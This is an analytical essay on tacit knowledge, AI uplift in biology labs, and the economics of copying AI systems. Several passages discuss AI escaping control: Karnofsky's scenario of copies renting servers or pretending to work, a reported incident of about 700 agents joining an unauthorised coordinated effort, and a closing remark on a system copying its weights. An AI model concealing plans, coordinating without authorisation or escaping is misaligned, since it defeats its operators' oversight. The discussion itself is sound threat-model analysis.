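In a simple example, intelligence halves the time this sort of rediscovery takes. Suppose a new laser fails for one of 16 equally likely reasons, and each trial takes a week. A builder who checks one reason at a time needs about eight weeks on average. A cleverer builder, who designs each trial to rule out half of the remaining reasons, needs four. With one trial a week that shows only whether the laser works, nobody can average less than four weeks, because no such trial can be relied on to rule out more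 than half of the possibilities. Running four lasers side by side could give the answer in one week, but would require more equipment.

Someone who had built the laser before might fix it in a day, because he would know which of the 16 reasons were much more likely than the others. Much of tacit knowledge may consist of such good guesses. An intelligent outsider can learn to make them, but only as fast as the trials can be run, and the speed of trials is one of the limits on Amodei's list.

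Tacit knowledge also becomes less necessary when manufacturers build it into equipment. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Later, laboratories could buy a machine and learn to use it. A newcomer to an established technique may therefore need less tacit knowledge than its inventors did.

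### A trial with 153 novices

An AI system might supply practical knowledge to someone who has none. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the best test of this so far. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols, and no laboratory training except in safety. Half of them, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

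Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6 per cent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but because so few people succeeded, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI reducing the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

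The partial results slightly favour AI. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner at that task, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

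The cell-growing task also provides some evidence about tacit knowledge. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a mentor, given eight weeks and unlimited attempts. Experts had expected the task to be hard, because people usually learn from a mentor how to keep cells free of contamination and judge their health by eye. Within the internet group, people who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed, so general ability seems to have helped them learn a manual skill.

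Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A video can show how to hold a pipette even if the person demonstrating it could not explain the technique. This fits an argument by Revill and Jefferson, who study biological weapons, that information technology has partly reduced the barrier of tacit knowledge.

### Why a written test can disagree with the laboratory

AI models do much better on written questions about the same kind of work. The non-profit SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure practical know-how. The test asks what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Three dozen leading experts averaged 22 per cent on parts of the test, according to *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* in the Hindustan Times. The latest models in May 2026 scored between 55 and 61 per cent.

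Novices who took the test with AI help scored 28 per cent, about half what the models scored alone. The comparison is rough because the models may not have been the same, but it suggests that people can fail to benefit from much of what a model can do, even when no laboratory work is involved.

One reason is that experts write the questions, and they already know which observations matter and how to describe them. A novice at a bench has to notice that the cells look odd, think it worth mentioning and describe it well enough for the model to help. Pictures could replace some of this description. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer AI model, says that 172 of the 279 questions in one version of the test require images. In the trial, though, 40 per cent of the people with AI help never uploaded a picture.

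A novice is also less likely than an expert to recognise a bad answer. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before joining them in the laboratory. The original study counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, so the success rate for the laboratory step was 41 per cent, not the 21 per cent implied by the original count. The lower rate had made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

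People who made the right choice may have been more capable than the rest, so 41 per cent is probably too high for the whole group. Even so, many of the failures came from a step that requires no manual skill, and the AI models often gave bad advice on it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how much a current model would help. It also does not show that someone could do the whole job alone, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks.

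### Learning what nobody wrote down

Polanyi observed that people can't explain everything they know, but a machine that learns from examples doesn't need an explanation. Collins gave school algebra as an example of knowledge that depends on unwritten rules. A pupil has to know that x means the same thing in chalk as in ink, but may stand for a different number in the next problem. Collins thought nobody could write out all such rules. Language models still use x correctly because they were trained on an enormous number of examples of its use.

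The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found something similar when they studied about 5,000 customer-support staff at a software company that gradually introduced an AI assistant. The assistant had learned from past conversations, including those of the best performers, and suggested replies while staff were talking to customers. Staff who had it solved about 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. New and less skilled workers gained the most, while the best gained very little. The less skilled workers also began to write more like the best ones, which suggests that the assistant was passing on habits that nobody had taught them.

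Customer support is close to an ideal case, because the whole job is done in text and the company had a record of how each conversation ended. Laboratory work leaves a poorer record. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) points out that many small decisions and repairs never appear in the methods section of a published paper. OpenAI similarly notes in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* that tests using pictures chosen for publication may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images of an ordinary day.

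Researchers have begun to use private laboratory records instead. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a test from the company Gamow Labs, uses 20 decisions from the records of real projects in drug discovery and genomics. AI agents receive everything recorded before each decision and must propose what to do next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory decided. A good biologist might also have chosen differently from the laboratory, so a perfect score is not a reasonable standard.

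The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the necessary knowledge, so they mostly lacked a sense of which facts mattered. The laser builders had a similar problem, since they had the equations but didn't know which parts needed care. Records of past decisions might teach a model some of that judgement, as records of conversations did in customer support.

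AI systems can also replace manual skill with robots. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and used it to lower the cost of making a protein without living cells. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes how GPT-5 designed the mixtures, a program checked that the robots could make them, and the results went back to GPT-5 for the next round. In six rounds over six months, the system tried more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost from $698 to $422 a gram, 40 per cent below the best published result. During the experiments, people mainly prepared and loaded the supplies.

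*A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that people chose the problem and set the limits within which GPT-5 worked. The biggest improvement came when they gave it internet access and data analysis tools, but they also improved two of the biological ingredients at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the gain was due to GPT-5. The experiment does show that robots can run thousands of trials where no one has a feel for the right mixture, provided that the trials are cheap and each result is a number.

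Most laboratories do not yet work like this. In a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, 54 per cent saw AI delivering value in documents for regulators, but only 1 per cent saw it doing so in hands-on laboratory work, according to R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps less in the laboratory.

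### What other people have to grant

Machines can learn knowledge most easily from work that produces records of both what people did and how it turned out. Customer support already produces such records, and cameras and sensors could produce them for much manual work. The same equipment can reduce Hayek's problem by reporting local facts sooner. But somebody has to install it, and people may object to being recorded or behave differently when they are.

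Trial and error can replace a missing record where attempts are quick and cheap and the result is obvious, as with growing cells or building a small laser. It works less well for someone acting in secret, because failures take time and may attract attention. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that American intelligence agencies followed South Africa's small, covert nuclear weapons programme in reasonable detail. Trial and error also helps little with a task that allows only one attempt, such as seizing power from a government that would respond to the first failure.

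Access to other knowledge depends on people's consent. An outsider cannot work out by experiment what a shop manager knows about tomorrow's delivery, and the manager may have reasons to lie. A system that breaks into computers can steal documents, as the spy Klaus Fuchs stole them for the Soviet Union, but it will not find in them what nobody wrote down. Skilled people, or their governments, can also withdraw their help. After the Second World War, for example, an American law cut Britain off from the nuclear weapons programme on which British scientists had worked.

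Some social knowledge may not belong to any individual. Taber (2013), reviewing a later book by Collins, describes Collins's idea of *collective* tacit knowledge, which a society holds and its members pick up by taking part in it. One example is knowing what counts as a polite refusal or a binding promise. Language models have clearly learned much of this from text. But a promise binds only if others accept the one making it as a party to the agreement, and that remains their decision however much the one making it has learned.

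Whether people share what they know depends partly on whether they fear being overtaken. Among the laser builders, small university laboratories told one another little because they feared that a better-equipped rival would take their ideas and get ahead. The British defence laboratory helped everyone, in Collins's view because it was too far ahead to feel threatened. People who thought an AI system was about to overtake them would have the same reason to keep quiet as the small laboratories. At present, though, many treat AI as a helper. In a November 2025 survey of 150 laboratory scientists, which R&D World also reports, 45 per cent were using public AI tools through their personal accounts.

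## What does it add that AI systems can be copied and reassigned?

A laboratory that relied on one technician's "golden hands" to copy DNA could lose that skill if she resigned, because she might not be able to teach it to anyone else. An AI system's skills are stored in a file of numbers, its *weights*, which the owner can copy exactly. The copy includes any tacit knowledge the system has picked up, because no one has to explain what is in a file to copy it.

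Two copies of an AI system with the same weights, instructions and documents are interchangeable. They may answer the same question differently, because most language models generate text partly at random, but one copy asked twice varies in the same way. Two surgeons with the same training are not interchangeable in this sense, and neither are two different AI models with the same overall score.

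Copies of an AI system diverge as they work. One that has spent a month helping on a hospital ward will have notes that a fresh copy lacks. But the hospital can give the fresh copy those notes in seconds, whereas it loses much of what an experienced nurse knows about a ward when she leaves.

An owner can also retarget a copy by giving it a different job. New instructions and documents are often enough, and further training, when needed, usually takes days or weeks, whereas a person may need years to change profession. Retargeting can't give a model abilities that its training never developed, and further training can damage some skills while improving others. Within those limits, an owner can move one copy to a new job while other copies continue the old one. Even the most versatile person can do only one job at a time, so a government that moves its best mathematician from weather forecasting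 to codebreaking loses his work on forecasting.

### From emulated lawyers to automated firms

The economist Robin Hanson worked out many of the consequences of copying long before useful language models existed. In *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), he supposed that engineers could scan a human brain and run a model of it on a computer without understanding how the brain works as a whole. He called this model an upload.

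Hanson's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees because the copy could earn enough to make its life worth living. The same reasoning applies to each further copy. A single lawyer who reasons this way is enough to push the pay of all contract lawyers down to about the lowest wage she would accept, and many of the lawyers still working would then be copies of her. If no upload had learned a trade, investors could pay to train one and recover the money from its copies.

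Suppose, with invented numbers, that training costs $1 million and the hardware for each worker costs $10,000 a year. In the first year, one trained worker costs $1,010,000, but 1,000 copies cost $11,000 each. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of hardware costs. He also expects firms to copy whole teams that work well together, and to delete most copies after one short task.

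Nobody can yet scan a human brain in this way, but much of the economics also applies to language models, which their owners can already copy. The main difference is that Hanson's lawyer, unlike a language model, decides whether to be copied and keeps what she earns.

Dwarkesh Patel applied similar ideas to companies in his 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*. He imagines AI systems that can do basically anything a person can, and argues that people focus too much on how clever each one would be and too little on copying. Google cannot hire a million engineers as good as its best, but it could buy the computing power to run a million copies of an AI that good. Copies of an AI version of its chief executive could replace 30,000 middle managers, and a central copy could absorb what all the others had learned. Money, as a power resource, would then convert into computing power,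 and computing power into expertise, at a price known in advance.

Patel says he is only 25 per cent sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work. His weakest assumption may be that the copies would all serve the company's interests, so managers would no longer have to worry about employees with aims of their own. He does expect this problem to get worse between the AI managers, who would know everything about the company, and the shareholders, who would know almost nothing.

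### How many copies could there be?

Holden Karnofsky used copying to argue that AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes, he supposes that a company has built a system about as capable as a person working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky assumes 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ operations a second for each copy, so the training computation would run one copy for

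10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

or about 317 million years. The company could therefore run about 317 million copies for a year each. That is around 6 per cent of the world's working-age population, and over 100 times the size of the American armed forces.

The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the training took. If the company's hardware did all the training in three months, it could do four times as much computation in a year, enough to run nearly 1.3 billion copies at once. Karnofsky's figures describe a system he imagined for about 2036, so the table repeats the calculation for a large model of 2025. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. How much computation it takes to run is not public, so the table assumes a model that uses 100 billion of its parameters at a time, needs two operations per parameter for each token (a word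 or part of a word), and produces 50 tokens a second.

| | Karnofsky's assumptions | Large 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| Operations to train | 10³⁰ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Operations a second for each copy | 10¹⁴ | 10¹³ |
| Copies the training computation could run for a year | 317 million | 1.6 million |
| Copies at once on the training hardware, if training took three months | 1.3 billion | 6.3 million |

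The last row is probably too high, because chips usually do much less useful arithmetic per second when they generate text than when they train a model. If they did a tenth as much, the 2025 hardware could run about 630,000 copies. That is still about three times Patel's figure of 200,000 for Google's workforce, and the copies don't need sleep. Amodei's estimate in *The Adolescence of Technology* is higher. He expects the resources used to train a powerful model to run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, with clusters of about that size by around 2027.

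These are counts of copies, and a copy of a 2025 model is not equivalent to a skilled worker. The best systems of 2025 failed at nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and running more copies of a system that fails at a job usually doesn't get the job done. The calculation also assumes that the company stops using its hardware to train the next model. Karnofsky avoids the problem of quality by assuming a human-level system, so his numbers apply only if someone builds one and don't measure how close anyone is to doing so.

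He considers the objection that people could switch off the servers, and answers that the copies could recruit human allies to rent other servers, or stay on the company's own machines while appearing to do their jobs. That is possible, but it depends on a very large number of copies keeping a secret. If each of 1,000 copies independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving the plan away, the chance that none did would be about 37 per cent. Copies of one system would not be independent, which could make them much better or much worse at keeping a secret.

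### Where experts go when they stop being scarce

Copying also changes which problems get an expert's attention. Amodei has written of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Genius on Demand*, asked where a manager would send them. In their model, questions lie along a line with one known answer in the middle, and d is a question's distance from that answer. A routine worker extrapolates from what is already known, so the value of his work is

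1 − d/q

until d reaches q, beyond which he is too uncertain to answer at all. A genius works out each answer afresh, at a cost that rises with the square of the distance, and so produces

1 − ηd²

The value of an AI genius's work follows the same formula with an equal or higher η. The table shows the results for invented values of q (0.25) and η (1 for people and 2 for AI systems).

| Distance from known answer | Routine worker | Human genius | AI genius |
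|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

While geniuses are scarce, the manager should send them where they add most to what a routine worker could do. In this example, a genius adds 0.39 on the easiest of the three questions, 0.94 on the middle one and 0.75 on the hardest. The few geniuses therefore go to questions just beyond the routine workers' reach, and many of the hardest questions go unanswered. A hospital might similarly give its specialists the cases that are slightly too hard for its junior doctors.

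If AI geniuses then become available in unlimited numbers, they can take every question that nobody was answering. Human geniuses move to the hardest questions, because their lead over AI is largest there (0.25, against 0.01 on the easiest). Routine workers may stay where they are at first, but with these numbers AI outperforms them at every distance, so a manager who is free to reorganise will eventually replace them all.

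The model is useful for thinking about power because it shows how scarcity limits the use of a versatile resource. A country with ten first-rate codebreakers has to choose which codes to attack, however many they could break in principle, but with enough copies of an equally good AI system it could attack them all. However, Agrawal and colleagues get this result partly by treating AI geniuses as effectively unlimited. They also assume that the best people are never worse than AI. Without that assumption, there might be no question on which a human genius did better.

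### Why 1,000 copies do less than 1,000 times the work

Some of the work in most projects has to happen in a particular order. If s is the share of a task that must be done in sequence and n is the number of copies, the speedup is at most

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

Amdahl's law describes how the sequential part of a task limits the speedup from adding copies. When a tenth of the task is sequential, ten copies finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, 100 copies 9.2 times and 1,000 copies 9.9 times. No number of copies can finish it more than ten times as fast.

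In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested the law on teams of up to five identical agents, giving each team 20 small programming jobs. Teams worked considerably faster than a single agent when 18 of the jobs were independent, but were barely faster when 16 depended on each other. Even on the most divisible tasks, teams were typically about 2.2 times as fast as a single agent. This fell significantly short of the speedup the law allows, mostly because of two of the three models tested.

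*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that much of scientific discovery is sequential, since researchers have to understand one breakthrough before they can make the next. It predicts that a country of geniuses would work best as a small team of thinkers directing a great many assistants, as on the Manhattan Project, and that the best size for that team will shrink as agents improve. The argument is theoretical and not based on measurements. Faster copies would shorten any sequential thinking, but not the time spent waiting for cells to grow.

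Amdahl's law limits how much sooner copies can finish one task, but not how many separate tasks they can do at once. 1,000 copies can translate 1,000 unrelated contracts in the time one copy takes to translate one. Copying therefore helps most with work that comes in many independent pieces, such as answering customers or searching different programs for flaws, and least with a single plan in which each step depends on the last.

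Copies also make the same mistakes. If 1,000 copies estimate something and their errors have a correlation of 0.1, their average answer is only as reliable as the average of 9.9 independent estimates. This matches the earlier figure from Amdahl's law because the formula is the same, with the correlation in place of s. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate from a small trial how many of a team's agents contribute independent evidence and whether adding more would help.

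An owner can reduce shared errors by mixing different models, but then gives up some of the interchangeability that made copying attractive. Hanson suggested in 1994 that a large family of copies might do badly in creative trades because its members thought alike. Thinking alike can also be a weakness in a conflict, because an opponent who finds an argument that fools one copy can use it on all the others, whereas a spy who corrupts one general still has to corrupt the others separately.

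### Does adding agents help?

Groups of agents have to use computation to divide the work and tell one another what they have found. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams across 260 combinations of model, task and form of organisation, with about the same amount of computation for each. On average the teams did 0.3 per cent worse, but the results varied enormously.

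| Task | Single agent's score | Best team's score | Worst team's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.35 | 0.63 | at least 57% above the single agent |
| Software repair | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Planning in a crafting game | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.17 |

Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read the news and another the company's filings, while a coordinator combines the results. In the crafting game, an agent has to look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object, in that order. Teams split these short jobs into unnecessary parts and used up their computation on messages. Kim and colleagues also found that mistakes spread much further when agents worked separately and nobody checked the results than when a coordinator checked them.

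Because the budgets were equal, each member of a team had less computation than a single agent. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether to divide a fixed amount of computation, but it is weaker evidence about an owner who can give every new copy as much as the first.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) doubled a group from 10 agents to 20 and kept the other settings the same. Most models completed more tasks in total, but nearly all became less efficient. On the paper's measure of efficiency, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 99.8 to 73.2 per cent and OpenAI's o3-mini from 95.4 to 46.8 per cent, apparently because agents could not keep up with one another's requests. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also found that adding agents helped at first and then brought diminishing returns.

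Better organisation can probably reduce these losses, but some may be hard to avoid. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) points out that agents have to compress their reasoning into short messages, and that a large organisation loses information each time a message passes up a level. Patel expects future systems to avoid this by exchanging internal representations instead of writing to each other. If that works, coordination will be less of a problem than today's experiments suggest, but steps that depend on earlier ones will still have to be done in order.

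### Large numbers of agents in practice

Companies already run agents in much larger groups than these experiments used. Anthropic has said that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. Copying on this scale is therefore practical, but the figure doesn't measure how much useful work the agents did or how much of it people had to correct.

The port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, is better evidence of output. Porting means rewriting existing software for a new language or platform, and AI agents helped do this for Bun in 11 days. Porting is close to an ideal task for copies because many agents can work on different parts at the same time. The old program also shows what each part of the new one should do, and tests can check the result, whereas few political or military problems have a working solution to follow.

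METR's August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face break-in found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had joined a single effort that nobody at the company had authorised. This supports Karnofsky's assumption that large numbers of agents could coordinate, and counts against Patel's assumption that copies would reliably serve the company that runs them. But about 500 agents did not take part, so even agents in similar circumstances do not all act alike. The company also found out and could stop the agents, because they ran on computers it controlled.

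### Is the fungible resource intelligence or computing power?

The researcher Carl Shulman observes in *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* that software such as Microsoft Windows can be copied freely, while hardware has to be paid for. Once a good model exists, the number of problems it can work on depends largely on how many chips its owner can buy or rent. This suggests that computing power, rather than intelligence, behaves like money.

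Computing power is fungible in some ways. An hour on one chip is about as good as an hour on another of the same type, cloud companies sell these hours at a published price, and buyers can use them for almost any program. But computing power is a poor store of value, because nobody can save an unused hour and chips soon go out of date. It also depends on physical sites, since large data centres need a great deal of electricity and are hard to hide. And a cloud company can close a customer's account in a moment.

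Much of computing power's versatility also comes from the models it runs. A data centre can forecast the weather or render a film without a language model, but it needs one to draft a treaty, and the model needs at least a computer to run on. Because the two are complements, whichever is harder to get gives its owner the advantage. If everyone can download equally good models, whoever has the most chips has the advantage. If one company has a much better model, a rival cannot make up the difference just by buying more chips, unless it can steal or copy the model.

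The work of preparing problems for AI systems may be scarcer than either. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, a comment on the model of Agrawal and colleagues, points out that somebody has to turn a messy need into a task an AI system can attempt, by specifying the job, supplying the data and checking the result. Let z be the chance that the system solves a problem worth 1, and C the cost of preparing the problem. If C is less than z, businesses keep preparing problems until they have used all the available computing power, which then earns z − C per problem. With z at 0.8 and C at 0.5, that is 0.3. If C rises to 0.9, preparing new problems no longer pays. Any computing power beyond what existing problems can use then sits idle, and its price falls to zero.

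Garicano's calculation assumes that the AI system can work without a person. Where it can't, people are the scarce resource. By 2017 software was outperforming radiologists on some tests, yet he reports that their pay and the demand for them are now at record levels, partly because hospitals still need someone to take responsibility for the diagnosis.

For a system acting against its owner's wishes, computing power is likely to be the tighter limit. An escaping system might copy its weights to another machine in a few hours. But under the assumptions above for a 2025 model, running 630,000 copies would take as much hardware as training the model did, and other people would own all of it.
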